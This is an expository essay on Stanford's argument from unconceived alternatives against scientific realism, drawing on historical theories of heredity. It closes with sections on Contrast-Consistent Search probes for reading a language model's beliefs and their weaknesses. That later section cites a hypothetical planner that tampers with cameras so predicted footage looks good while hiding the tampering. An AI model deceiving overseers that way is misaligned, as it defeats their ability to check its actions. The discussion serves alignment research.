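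According to pangenesis, every cell in the body throws off tiny particles, which Darwin called gemmules. They circulate, multiply by dividing, collect in the reproductive cells, and direct growth in the offspring. Novick and Scholl describe how this explains all four facts. Gemmules from the parent's organs make the child's organs similar, and gemmules from an organ that has changed pass on the change. A limb regrows because the amputation site attracts gemmules, and an ancestral trait reappears when gemmules become active after lying dormant for several generations.

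Darwin's theory of heredity held that the parent's body produces the features of the child's body. He did not think of the alternative that modern genetics accepts, in which both bodies develop from the same hereditary material. A mother and son both have brown eyes, for example, because they carry the same genes, not because her eyes send anything to him that makes his eyes brown.

Stanford has two kinds of evidence that Darwin never thought of a common cause, as opposed to having considered and rejected it. The first is that Darwin "showed no evidence of having considered and rejected the idea of a common cause", as Sample quotes Stanford. This would be weak evidence alone, because authors do not report every idea they discard. The second is that Darwin failed to grasp the idea even when his cousin, Francis Galton, presented it to him. He should have recognised it if he had already considered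 and rejected it.

Darwin's general view of heredity may explain why the idea was so foreign to him. Winther (2000), in *Darwin on Variation and Heredity*, argues that Darwin saw heredity as a process of development, not transmission. Someone who thinks of inheriting a trait as growing it again has little reason to imagine a separate stock of material passed down the generations.

Darwin was also confident of pangenesis. In print he called it a "provisional hypothesis", but in February 1868 he wrote to his friend Joseph Hooker that if it failed now, someone else would one day revive it under another name. Several other biologists seriously doubted the theory, as some of Stanford's critics emphasise.

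Stanford says a common cause was as promising as pangenesis for explaining what Darwin regarded as the central phenomena. This is true of family resemblance, and of traits that skip generations, since hereditary material can pass down without visible effect. It is less obviously true of acquired characteristics. If a blacksmith's arms grow strong with work, the common-cause idea doesn't explain how that change could get into hereditary material that his arms did not produce. A common-cause theory could allow for exceptions, as Galton's did, but the evidence as Darwin understood it gave pangenesis some advantage. Biologists now think his evidence about acquired characteristics was mistaken.

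Galton had tested pangenesis by transfusing blood between rabbits of different breeds to see whether gemmules in the blood would affect the offspring, and found no effect. In 1875 he proposed his own theory. He called the many hereditary elements in a fertilised egg, taken together, the "stirp". Only some of these elements become active and grow into the cells of the body. The others stay latent and supply the next generation's stirp. On this theory, parents and children are alike because they draw on a common stock of hereditary elements. Galton had thought of the alternative that Darwin missed, but he missed two others.

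- Galton assumed that an active element *turns into* part of the body, as a seed turns into a plant. He did not consider that it might direct the building of the body and survive, as a recipe survives the baking of a cake.
- He also assumed that an active element always has its effect. He did not consider that the effect might depend on which other elements are present. In pea plants, for example, the hereditary factor for white flowers has no visible effect if the plant also has the factor for purple ones.

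The wording of Galton's *A Theory of Heredity* suggests that he thought the basic picture was beyond question and only the details remained to be determined. Darwin had written that the body consists of many "organic units", each with its own properties and partly independent of the others. Galton begins by saying that this hypothesis, with everything it implies, "must lie at the foundation of the science of heredity".

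A difficulty in the theory also suggests that in 1875 it had not occurred to Galton that active elements might direct growth and survive. If forming the body uses up the active elements, a parent can hardly ever pass them on. Children then do not get the elements responsible for their father's visible features, so it is hard to see why they resemble him, unless his latent elements happen to be much like his active ones. Elements that survived would not have created this problem, so Galton would have had a strong reason to mention the possibility if he had thought of it. He probably noticed the difficulty during his later statistical work, and in 1889 he quietly dropped the claim that active elements do not pass to the offspring.

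The second missed idea is a less clear example, because someone had already thought of at least part of it. Gregor Mendel described the inheritance of white and purple flowers in 1866, but almost nobody appreciated his paper until 1900, and Galton and most other biologists did not know of it.

The German zoologist August Weismann had more evidence about cells than Darwin or Galton, because microscopists had by then observed in detail how they divide. In his theory of the germ-plasm, a special hereditary substance passes from one generation to the next, and the cells of the body contribute nothing to it. To explain how a single egg gives rise to muscle, nerve, skin and many other kinds of cell, he proposed that the hereditary material divides unequally as the embryo grows. Each new cell gets a different share, until a muscle cell has only the material for muscle. He also believed that the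 material is used up in doing its work.

Biologists now think that nearly every cell in the body keeps a full copy of the hereditary material, and that different cells use different parts of it. Judging by his own reasoning, Weismann did not conceive of any theory like this. He argued that one *must* suppose that the material divides unequally and that it is consumed. His argument for unequal division works only if cells with identical material would have to be identical. The modern idea is an obvious exception, so if he had considered and rejected it, he would have had to explain what was wrong with it. That makes his reasoning better evidence of an unconceived alternative than Darwin's silence.

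It is harder to judge whether the evidence supported the missed rival as well as it supported Weismann's theory. Stanford says that no evidence was available on these points, and infers that Weismann cannot have ignored the rival because of the evidence. That inference is reasonable, but the lack of evidence also means that Weismann had little reason to believe his own claims on these points. A cautious biologist would have suspended judgement about them without having heard of unconceived alternatives. The case is strong evidence that a very able scientist can overlook a serious possibility, but weaker evidence that well-confirmed theories have rivals of this kind.

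Many realists would say that they believe only theories that have made successful new predictions. Stanford answers that Weismann's theory did. It implied that a special kind of cell division must leave egg and sperm cells with only half the usual hereditary material, and such a division does occur. But the example is weaker than it sounds, because the embryologist Edouard van Beneden had already observed the division, and Stanford relies on Weismann's own account for the claim that he predicted it before learning of van Beneden's observation.

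### Physics, chemistry and the domains Stanford exempts

The book also contains a much shorter list of successions in other fields where Stanford thinks the same thing happened, though he does not study these in detail. The examples from physics and chemistry are as follows.

| Field | Theories, in the order in which scientists accepted them |
|---|---|
| Mechanics | Aristotle's, Descartes's, Newton's, then relativity and quantum mechanics |
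| Chemistry | A few basic elements; early theories of small particles; phlogiston, a substance that burning things were thought to release; Lavoisier's oxygen chemistry; Dalton's atoms; modern physical chemistry |
| Heat | Caloric, a fluid that flows from hot things to cold ones; later thermodynamics |
| Light | Particles, waves, then quantum theory |
| Electricity and magnetism | Streams of invisible matter, waves and stresses in an ether, then modern electromagnetism |

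Stanford writes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that, in mechanics, the evidence available while each theory dominated also gave compelling support to each later theory. This is partly right for Newton and Einstein. Relativity and Newton's theory make almost the same predictions about slow objects and weak gravity, so nearly everything that anyone could measure in 1700 fitted both. But when two theories fit the evidence equally well, Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their prior probabilities unchanged. A physicist in 1700 who somehow heard of relativity, with its claims that moving clocks run slow and that gravity bends space and time, could reasonably have thought it much less probable than Newton's theory.

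The list also cannot establish that scientists had failed to conceive of the later theory, which is what the studies of heredity are meant to show. Ideas related to some later theories were already around. The ancient Greeks, for example, discussed atoms long before Dalton, though not in a form that anyone could test against chemical measurements.

Stanford limits his challenge to eliminative inference to theoretical questions on which scientists have grounds to suspect that they have overlooked plausible answers. A mechanic who knows the few things that can stop a particular engine from starting, or a detective with four suspects in a locked house, may have no such grounds. The challenge is most serious in what he calls remote domains. Novick and Scholl explain that remoteness is relative to human perception. Things can be remote because they are too small or too far away, and processes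 because they happen too fast or too slowly. Remoteness is also a matter of degree, so an amoeba is less remote than a quark, and a dinosaur is less remote than an animal from before the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago.

Stanford therefore draws his line in a different place from van Fraassen, who separates what people can observe from what they can't. Konstantinou notes that Stanford leaves some unobservable things unchallenged. Conversely, van Fraassen would count an ancient animal as observable if a person who was there could have seen it, but for Stanford it might still belong to a remote domain.

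The objection still applies to a very wide range of theories. Ruhmkorff quotes Stanford's conclusion that there is reason to doubt "virtually all" of the fundamental theories about remote domains that are central to the modern scientific worldview. Konstantinou lists three examples of vulnerable conclusions: nothing can travel faster than light, spiders and human beings share an ancestor, and life on Earth began when self-replicating molecules emerged from a chemical soup.

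Stanford's argument threatens some conclusions more than others. Chemists can think of many ways in which life might have started, and they have plausibly missed some. Whether spiders and humans share an ancestor is a yes-or-no question, which biologists can test without listing every possible history of life. If the two had independent origins, it would be very surprising that both use nearly the same genetic code and build many similar proteins. Stanford's argument would cast doubt on their common ancestry only if there were reason to expect an unconceived explanation of these similarities that did not involve common descent. A detailed account of what the ancestor was like would be much more vulnerable.

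### Using theories without believing them

Stanford defends a form of instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for predicting events and intervening in the world, and he does not recommend that scientists give them up. Some earlier instrumentalists held that claims about unobservable things have no literal meaning. Stanford accepts that these claims have literal meaning and that scientists need them. He denies only that people should believe the theoretical claims of our fundamental theories.

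Most physicists already treat Newton's mechanics this way. They rely on it to calculate the path of a spacecraft, but they do not believe that gravity is a force acting across empty space. An instrumentalist of Stanford's kind would take the same attitude to general relativity. She would still have beliefs about ordinary objects and about what will happen to them if she acts on the theory. Konstantinou mentions the supposed justification for this asymmetry, which is that people have never had to give up their ordinary talk of things in the way that physicists have given up one theory of particles after another.

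The weak point is that Stanford does not explain in any detail how using a theory differs from believing it. A chemist designs a drug to fit a pocket in a protein, computes how tightly it will bind, and gives it to patients when the tests go well. It is hard to say what she would do differently if she also believed in the protein. Van Fraassen's example of the walker at the crevasse shows that an action can be reasonable without the belief that it will succeed, but the walker is desperate, while the chemist is fully confident in her methods.

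An instrumentalist might do at least two things differently. She might trust a theory less in conditions that nobody has tested. Astronomers who believed Newton's theory had a reason to expect it to work for Mercury as it had for Uranus, whereas an instrumentalist could rely on it only as far as its record extended. She might also spend more on looking for radically different theories, since she thinks there are probably some to find. But the first difference creates a problem for her. Every prediction goes somewhat beyond past tests, and scientists usually decide whether a new case is similar to the old ones by asking what their theories imply. A chemist who expects a protein to behave in the human body as it did in a test tube is relying on beliefs about what proteins are.

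## Whether past failures count against present theories

Stanford's instrumentalist withholds belief from today's theories because earlier ones failed. Devitt (2009), in *Are Unconceived Alternatives a Problem for Scientific Realism?*, called this the most powerful challenge to realism but thought realists could meet it. Some realists say that Stanford's cases are too few or too selective. Others say that scientists today are better placed than Darwin was, or that the next theory will keep whatever matters in the present one. Philosophers also dispute which of the theories scientists missed count as serious rivals.

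### Three biologists and the rest of science

Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith objected in 2008 that Stanford's evidence is mostly about individuals. Darwin, Galton and Weismann each missed ideas that other biologists thought of within a few decades. A community can do things that none of its members can do alone, so three people's oversights do not show that science as a whole overlooks serious rivals to its theories.

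Ruhmkorff adds that "failing to exhaust the possibilities" can mean either that scientists are bad at noticing rivals or that there are too many rivals to consider. The heredity cases are evidence of the first, but that alone does not show that present theories have rivals, just as people's failure to notice tigers does not show that there are tigers nearby. Stanford's answer to Forber and Godfrey-Smith relies on the second meaning. He says that the space of serious theories seems to have no definite boundary, in which case no community could work through it in finite time. But he had earlier criticised Sklar for assuming much the same thing without argument, so he needs evidence for it.

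Ruhmkorff argues that the heredity cases can't provide that evidence, because biologists later gave up all three theories. Present theories can't be counted either way, since Stanford can't name their unconceived rivals and realists can't assume there are none. At most one of several incompatible theories of the same thing can be true, so when such theories succeed one another, the earlier ones are bound to look like failures. Ruhmkorff concludes that the effective sample size is one.

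He is right that past failures do not straightforwardly count against the current theory, but they are still informative. Suppose that a field has either 4 possible theories or 100, with even odds, and that exactly one is true. Scientists think of them one at a time in random order and drop each false one when the evidence refutes it. They have now dropped three. The chance that the first three theories are all false is 25 per cent if there are 4 and 97 per cent if there are 100, so the probability that there are 100 has risen from 50 to about 80 per cent. But the probability that the current theory is true has also risen, from 13 per cent for the first theory to 21 per cent for the fourth, because if there were only 4 theories, the last one left must be true. If the field had instead had either 2 possible theories or 100, the same three failures would have lowered the probability from about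 26 per cent to 1 per cent. The effect of past failures therefore depends on how many theories there might have been, which is what is in dispute.

Park (2019), in *New objections to the problem of unconceived alternatives*, argues that if the space of possible theories is unlimited, pessimists have to justify their assumption that scientists have probably not yet reached the true ones. This is a fair demand to make of Stanford, who agrees that the bare possibility of a rival is no reason for doubt. But it does not give anyone a reason to believe a theory, and Ruhmkorff concedes that realists still have to provide one.

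Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, defends Stanford's choice to sample scientists instead of theories. Nobody can say how many theories physicists considered between 1800 and 1850, because it is unclear where one theory ends and the next begins, but one can at least count the physicists. Magnus uses the same distinction against the philosopher Alexander Bird, who listed discoveries that nobody has ever overturned. To answer Stanford, Bird would instead need to list fields in which nobody later thought of a new serious possibility. Still, being able to count the population is of limited use if the sample consists of three eminent men working on one problem.

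Magnus also offers a reason to expect unconceived rivals that does not depend on the cases. People can consider only a handful of possibilities at once, and, as the historian Thomas Kuhn described, scientists make progress by sharing a framework of assumptions that they do not question all at the same time. Waiting until somebody had surveyed every alternative would be counterproductive. So the way science succeeds would itself leave rivals unexplored, which would explain why so many past theories turned out to be false. Magnus remarks that realists should find this explanation hard to refuse, because they rely on inference to the best explanation. He admits that a realist could accept it and still say that the shared framework steers scientists towards approximately true theories.

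Stanford's argument also cannot use some good evidence. Frost-Arnold points out in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* that it excludes theories whose successors somebody had already conceived, and theories that scientists did not reach by eliminating alternatives. For example, ancient astronomers wrongly kept the earth at the centre of the universe even though Aristarchus had proposed that it goes round the sun, so their error was not a failure to conceive the alternative. Frost-Arnold concludes that someone who distrusts realism because of the historical record should not adopt Stanford's version of the argument.

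### Better-equipped scientists, more cautious institutions

Even if past scientific communities missed serious rivals to their theories, present ones may not. Godfrey-Smith thinks that eliminative inference works well only in a community of decent size with the right incentives, and that science now differs importantly from science in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries in its size and flow of information.

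Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, argues that if scientific communities have always been vulnerable to missing serious alternatives, realists must show that today's have improved so much that they come close to exhausting the serious possibilities. He also doubts that a better flow of information helps much. In Kevin Zollman's models of idealised scientific communities, agents who share more information agree sooner but are also more likely to settle on a mistaken view, because they drop the alternatives too quickly.

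His bolder answer is that scientists have become *worse* at developing radically new theories, because of three changes in how they work.

- In the middle of the nineteenth century, science became a profession. Earlier researchers often lived on private wealth or patronage and could pursue whatever ideas they liked, whereas professionals depended on their colleagues' opinion of their work.
- After the Second World War, governments began to pay for research through grants that panels of other scientists award to particular projects. A professional had previously had to impress colleagues with results, but now has to persuade them before starting.
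- Research has moved into large, hierarchical teams, in which young scientists spend years on a senior colleague's programme. Kuhn had thought that newcomers were the likeliest source of revolutionary ideas.

Stanford cites an experiment in which reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments above invented studies of unorthodox ones, although the evidence was equally strong. He also cites figures from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where the median age at which a researcher with a PhD first led a grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Scientists under 40 won more than half of the competitive awards in 1980 and fewer than 17 per cent in 2003. He gives more weight to officials who run the system than to disappointed applicants, who can be expected to complain. Raynard Kington, then acting director of the NIH, said that the system was good at ruling out bad research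 but probably discouraged "really transformative research".

This is good evidence that grant panels are cautious. It is weaker evidence that people think of fewer theories, since many of the figures concern expensive laboratory work, and a new idea about heredity needs no funding. The comparison with the past is also awkward for Stanford because Darwin, a gentleman amateur, had all the freedom that Stanford describes and is still the leading example of someone who missed a rival theory. Stanford says it is hard to weigh these changes against others, such as a more diverse membership, and that today's communities are almost certainly better at testing theories. But his original argument depends only on the modest answer, which is unaffected by the doubts about the bolder one.

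Devitt argues that scientists have better methods than their predecessors, so present theories need not share the fate of past ones. Wray (2016) replies in *Method and Continuity in Science* that scientists will go on developing new methods, and that some of these will produce data that nobody can reconcile with the accepted theories. He may be right about some fields, but new methods can also confirm what scientists already believe. Biologists in Darwin's day could not sequence DNA, and later sequencing strongly supported common descent.

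Appealing to better methods and better theories also leaves a gap in the realist's case. Lipton once compared science to natural selection, in which we would expect unfit theories to be discarded if the surviving ones were improving. Magnus replies that selection can work only on theories scientists have thought of.

If nobody has found a rival to a theory, how much that means depends on how well people have looked. Dellsén uses this point to reply to Stanford in "Realism and the Absence of Rivals" (2017). He argues that the probability that a theory has an undiscovered rival depends on social and historical factors, including how scientists organise their communities and how long ago they accepted the theory. His approach resembles the no-alternatives argument, but it draws attention to the scientists doing the searching.

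Stanford's claims about funding matter here because the less likely scientists are to find a rival theory, the less their failure to find one counts against its existence. Suppose there is an even chance that a theory has a serious undiscovered rival and that, if the rival exists, scientists have a 30 per cent chance of finding it in any given decade. After three decades without a discovery, the probability that it exists falls to about 26 per cent. If a cautious community has only a 5 per cent chance of finding it per decade, the probability falls only to about 46 per cent. Time alone is therefore a poor guide. Newton's theory went more than two centuries without a rival as good as general relativity, but during that time physicists had little reason to look for one and lacked much of the mathematics they would have needed.

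Ruhmkorff argues in a later paper, *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, that scientists may get evidence against the existence of plausible unconceived rivals only in the long run. Until then, he thinks, people may rationally be more optimistic or more pessimistic about the truth of the best theories, partly because requiring everyone to be an instrumentalist could disrupt science. The risk of disruption is a reason to let scientists act as though their theories were true, but it is harder to see how it could make believing those theories more reasonable.

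### What the next theory would keep

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, advises realists to grant that present theories have unconceived rivals. Realists already expect better theories to replace today's. They need to show that some parts of present theories, including parts about unobservable things, will survive. Fresnel, whose wave theory of light assumed an ether, worked out equations for how much light a surface reflects and how much passes through. Physicists have abandoned the ether, but they still accept the equations as part of Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Realists had already given this kind of reply to the pessimistic induction, so Chakravartty calls Stanford's problem "something of a novel red herring".

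One of Stanford's two replies, in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003), is that realists who save only parts of a theory give up so much that their victory amounts to a defeat. Some realists say, for example, that scientists were always referring to the same thing by "electron" however much they disagreed about it. If that is all realists can save, present physicists could be talking about something real and still be badly mistaken about what it is.

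His other reply is that we use present theories to judge both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it successful, so it is no surprise when the two match. Nineteenth-century physicists generally thought that a wave needed a medium, so they would hardly have picked out the ether as the dispensable part. A realist who wants to believe parts of present theories needs a rule that scientists can apply before they know which parts will survive.

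Chakravartty accepts that this is a serious demand and strengthens it by noting that future replacements may discard even the parts that have survived so far. He then proposes that we believe in properties that scientists understand well enough to manipulate in highly systematic ways, with the degree of belief matching how good this control is. J. J. Thomson, Robert Millikan, Ernest Rutherford and Niels Bohr had very different ideas of the electron, but they all believed in its negative charge and could use it to produce predictable effects. By this standard the heredity cases are easy targets, since Darwin, Galton and Weismann could not manipulate gemmules, stirps or germ-plasm. A careful realist would not have been strongly committed to any of them.

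The rule meets Stanford's demand in form, because scientists could apply it now, but it is less clear that it would have given the right answers in the past. Eighteenth-century chemists could reliably turn the powder left by roasting a metal back into metal by heating it with charcoal. They believed that the charcoal was giving its phlogiston to the powder. Chemists now say that the charcoal takes oxygen out of the powder, so the earlier chemists had even the direction of transfer wrong. Chakravartty could reply that their control was not detailed enough, or that they were entitled to believe only that something passed between the charcoal and the powder. The second reply would save the rule, but it would reduce what realists can believe.

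Magnus disputes the charge that Stanford's argument is a red herring. Chakravartty's reply, if it works, answers both the pessimistic induction and Stanford's induction. But other replies to the pessimistic induction, such as that present theories are more successful than past ones, do not answer Stanford's.

Devitt defends a weaker form of scientific realism than many realists do. Devitt's *Realism/Anti-Realism* defines it as the claim that most of the essential unobservable things posited by well-established current theories exist independently of our minds. A realist of this kind could expect new theories to revise much of what scientists say about those things. They could keep believing in atoms through many changes in atomic theory, but not in something like the ether, which the next theory leaves out altogether.

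### Which missed theories count

Stanford's argument concerns only *serious* unconceived rivals, since far-fetched ones would not threaten present theories. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* (2022) distinguishes three possible meanings of "relevant" or "serious" and finds a problem with each.

On one reading, a rival is relevant if it really could be true, whatever anybody thinks. Someone who finds a paw print in her garden can reliably infer that a dog made it if no wolves live in the area. If wolves have moved in without her knowledge, the inference is unreliable even when a dog did make the print. But according to present science, phlogiston and disease-bearing vapours were never real possibilities, so nobody missed anything relevant by failing to think of them. The only relevant theory that past scientists in each field missed is then the present one. The result is much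 the same if a relevant rival is one that scientists *today* find plausible.

The remaining option is to ask whether the scientists of the time would have found the rival plausible. The long list of replaced theories is then usable only if somebody can show, for each case, how those scientists would have reacted to a theory they had never heard of. Kuhn's work suggests that they would often have dismissed it, because a new idea has little evidence at first and the established theory has a great deal.

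One repair is to count the new theory together with the supporting hypotheses that would have made it credible. Scientists may have conceived of continental drift, for example, while some of the support it needed was still missing. Wray and Darrell Rowbottom extend Stanford's argument in a similar direction, to experiments and instruments that nobody has yet thought of. But including the later *evidence* as well would go too far, because if we imagine scientists already having the evidence for a theory, almost anything becomes a serious rival, including Descartes's evil demon.

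Magnus makes a related objection to Stanford's test, under which a rival was serious if scientists later accepted it. If we woke up outside a computer simulation, as people do in some science-fiction stories, we would come to accept that we had been living in one, but we are still right to disregard that theory now. Magnus argues that physicists in 1785 would likewise have been right to disregard special relativity. An opponent of realism can reply that standards are unreliable if they lead scientists to dismiss the better theory. Realists answer that the standards improve along with the theories.

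These criticisms weaken the list more than the heredity cases. Galton proposed a common cause for the resemblance between parents and children only seven years after Darwin published pangenesis, from largely the same evidence, so at least one able scientist of the time found the idea plausible. Nobody has shown that a scientist in 1785 would have found relativity plausible. The physics entries, which seem the most impressive, therefore most need further argument.

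Muntean (2025) tries to reduce the number of rivals in another way. Some alternatives to an older theory may be impossible to conceive with that theory's own concepts. Some of these conflict with the empirical constraints on its successor, so a consistency requirement eliminates them. Past scientists may therefore have missed fewer serious rivals than it appears. This approach helps less with today's theories, because nobody knows their successors.

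### Turning the induction on philosophy

Stanford's conclusion is itself a philosophical position, and past philosophers repeatedly failed to think of serious objections to their views. Mizrahi (2016), in *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, uses this record in a reductio, an argument that derives an unacceptable result from the opponent's own assumptions. Mizrahi thinks that if Stanford's induction from the history of science is a good one, so is the parallel induction from the history of philosophy, and there are probably serious objections to scientific antirealism that nobody has thought of yet. It would follow that antirealism is not worthy of belief. Antirealists who deny a key premise of the reductio face a dilemma, since one induction or the other must undermine their view.

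The argument is awkward for someone who wants to assert antirealism as an established doctrine. It does not help realists, because realism is also a philosophical position and the same induction applies to it. A person can also doubt a particular theory without believing antirealism, just as a juror who learns that a witness has often been wrong can decline to rely on him without holding any general view about testimony. Stanford can use the historical record in the same way, provided that he treats it as a reason for caution about certain inferences and does not insist that everyone accept his instrumentalism.

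The induction from philosophy's record also supports less doubt than an induction from an equally bad record in science would. An unconceived objection may be answerable, and philosophers often keep a view by modifying it to meet an objection. But an unconceived rival that explains the evidence equally well lowers the probability of the accepted theory whether or not anyone finds a reply.

### Where the risk is greatest

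Magnus thinks Stanford claims too much when he extends his doubts to nearly all fundamental theories, given the limits Stanford sets on his own argument. Magnus suggests deciding case by case which claims fall within those limits. He does not expect a general failure rate, such as 90 per cent, that would apply to claims nobody has examined, because scientists rely on elimination for different reasons in different fields.

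This leaves many claims about remote things justified. Stanford doubts that gravity bends the light of distant stars, for example, but Magnus answers that eclipse observations have shown that the sun does this, and that the sun is a typical star. Extending the result to other stars requires an ordinary generalisation, not a list of rival theories. Magnus also points out that the present case for genes may not depend on eliminating rivals, as the case for nineteenth-century theories did, because biologists now alter particular genes and predict what will happen to the organism.

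Stanford also lists atoms among the things he considers doubtful. Yet physicists can move single atoms where they choose, and it is hard to imagine an unconceived theory on which there was nothing there to move. A theory of what atoms ultimately consist of is much more vulnerable to unconceived alternatives, since several very different accounts might be consistent with everything physicists can do with atoms.

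The induction is most threatening where scientists infer something only because it would explain the observations, cannot manipulate it, and have little idea what the alternatives might be. Magnus thinks that even realists should be cautious about dark energy, which cosmologists posit to explain why the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The acceleration may have a kind of cause that nobody has thought of, or general relativity may need correcting over very large distances, as Newton's theory did for Mercury's orbit.

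## How a consistency search picks a belief feature from a model's activations

Researchers who look for a language model's beliefs do not know in advance which properties its activations encode, even though they can record and alter every activation, an apparent advantage over cosmologists who study dark energy. When they pick one property as the model's belief, the real belief may not have been among their candidates, or another candidate may have been equally good.

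This line of work began with Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). A model that learns to imitate human writing may repeat human mistakes, and one that learns to write what people rate highly may state falsehoods they can't detect. Its output is then a poor guide to what it internally represents as true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had described an extreme case, in which a model predicts what cameras will show and a planner chooses actions for which the predicted footage looks good. Some of these actions tamper with the cameras. The model may represent the tampering, but the footage wouldn't reveal it. Burns and colleagues studied an easier case, yes-or-no questions that people can answer, so that they could check their results.

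### From contrast pairs to a probe

Researchers start by answering each question both ways. "Are cats mammals?" becomes the contrast pair "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text is true and the other false, and the researchers don't need to label which. They run both texts through the model and record the activations at the end of each, usually in one chosen layer.

The texts in a pair also differ in their last word, which is easy to detect but of no interest. The researchers remove this difference by normalisation, subtracting the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each one, and doing the same for the "No" texts. Suppose that in some direction a true "Yes" text scores 11 and a false one 9, while a true "No" text scores 3 and a false one 1. If half the texts of each kind are true, the averages are 10 and 2, so after the subtraction every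 true text scores 1 and every false text −1.

This works only if the correct answer is "Yes" for some questions and "No" for others. If "Yes" were correct for every question, all the "Yes" texts would score 11 and all the "No" texts 1, and every text would score 0 after the subtraction. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in their datasets, which requires knowing the answers.

The probe multiplies each normalised activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers treat this number as the probability that the text is true. Geometrically, the weights define a direction, and the total measures how far along it a text lies. If p⁺ is the probe's output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its output for the "No" text, the loss for the pair is

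loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by assigning 0.5 to every text, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises indecision. The confidence loss would not be enough alone either, since it is zero for a probe that assigns 0 to every text.

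| Output for "Yes" text | Output for "No" text | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 0.8125 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.9025 | 1.7125 |

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the average loss over all the pairs. Burns and colleagues repeated this ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss. To answer a question with it, they averaged p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checked whether the result was above 0.5.

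The probe has now sorted the questions into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group has the answer "Yes". A probe that gives 0.95 and 0.05 has the same loss as one that gives 0.05 and 0.95. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers to the test questions and reported the higher accuracy. Their evaluation therefore used labels, but only to choose between the two readings. This also means no probe can score below 50 per cent. The advantage is small for a probe that merely guesses, which would average about 52 per cent on 400 test questions.

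They also describe a way to tell which of the probe's two groups is the true one without using labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Spain" in different groups. If one group is true and the other false, then "Cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain" must be false, so the group the probe puts it in is the false one. This would require a model that can handle "and". It would work equally well for a probe that tracked what some community believes, as long as those beliefs follow the logic of "and". The method can therefore show which end of a feature corresponds to "true", but not whether the feature tracks truth.

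### Candidates, loss and conclusion

The method of Burns and colleagues can be read as an inference to the best explanation, though they don't present it that way. The candidates are all the probes that some choice of weights can express on the chosen activations, the loss ranks them, and the conclusion is that the probe with the lowest loss reads off what the model believes.

Generating the candidates seems safer here than in science because nobody has to think of them. Every linear probe, or weighted sum of activations, is available from the start. But the weights don't show what property the winning probe tracks. Somebody has to interpret it, and that further inference is again limited to the interpretations people have thought of.

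Burns and colleagues tested some alternative interpretations of their probe. Probes trained on one task usually worked about as well on others, which is evidence against their tracking a peculiarity of one dataset. The probe's accuracy also held up when absurd wrong answers were put in front of the questions, which suggests that it wasn't copying what the model was about to answer. In one model, this change lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's went from 82.1 to 83.8. They note that putting correct answers in front of the questions had a similar effect, so the model may just have been confused by unfamiliar text. Neither test rules out a probe that tracks what most people would say, because the answers used to check it also came from people.

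Averaged over ten datasets and five models, all much weaker than today's, the consistency probe was 71.2 per cent accurate. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one of the two options, were 67.2 per cent accurate, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. The consistency probe did well above chance without labels for the individual questions, but it improved on the models' own answers by only about a quarter as much as the labelled probe did.

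The conclusion that the probe identifies beliefs needs two further premises, and Burns and colleagues state both. The first is that truth has consistency properties "that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". The second, which they list as a limitation, is that some direction in the activations separates true texts from false ones. This requires that the model can judge whether a text is true and does so while processing it, and they say it is not clear when these conditions hold. Van Fraassen would ask them to justify the second premise, because if no such direction exists, the candidate set is a bad lot.

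### Arbitrary features with a perfect score

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, attacked the premise that few other features are as consistent as truth. Suppose someone adds an irrelevant word, such as "banana", to both texts of half the pairs, chosen at random. A probe that only detected the word would give both texts of a pair the same score and have a high loss. But a probe could achieve a low loss by giving high scores to "Yes" texts with the word and "No" texts without it, and low scores to the others.

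| Question | Correct answer | Word added | Truth probe ("Yes" text, "No" text) | Word probe ("Yes" text, "No" text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | No | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | Yes | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | Yes | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| Do fish have feathers? | No | No | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.05, 0.95 |

For the question about cats, the truth probe and the word probe give opposite answers, but each has a consistency loss of 0 and a confidence loss of 0.05², or 0.0025. Both probes have these same losses in every other row, so the loss gives no basis for choosing between them, even though the truth probe answers all four questions correctly and the word probe only two.

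Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems that generalise this. The first applies to any assignment of 1 or 0 to the questions. If a question is assigned h, a probe that gives h to the "Yes" text and 1 − h to the "No" text has a consistency loss of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Its confidence loss is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is 0. So for every possible set of answers, some probe has zero loss. Burns and colleagues trained on up to 600 questions per dataset, and 600 questions have 2⁶⁰⁰ possible sets of answers.

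The second theorem covers probes with a loss above zero. For any probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives exactly those answers and has the same loss. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the one in the set, the new probe replaces both outputs, p⁺ and p⁻, with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The consistency loss does not change, because it depends only on how far the two outputs are from adding up to 1.

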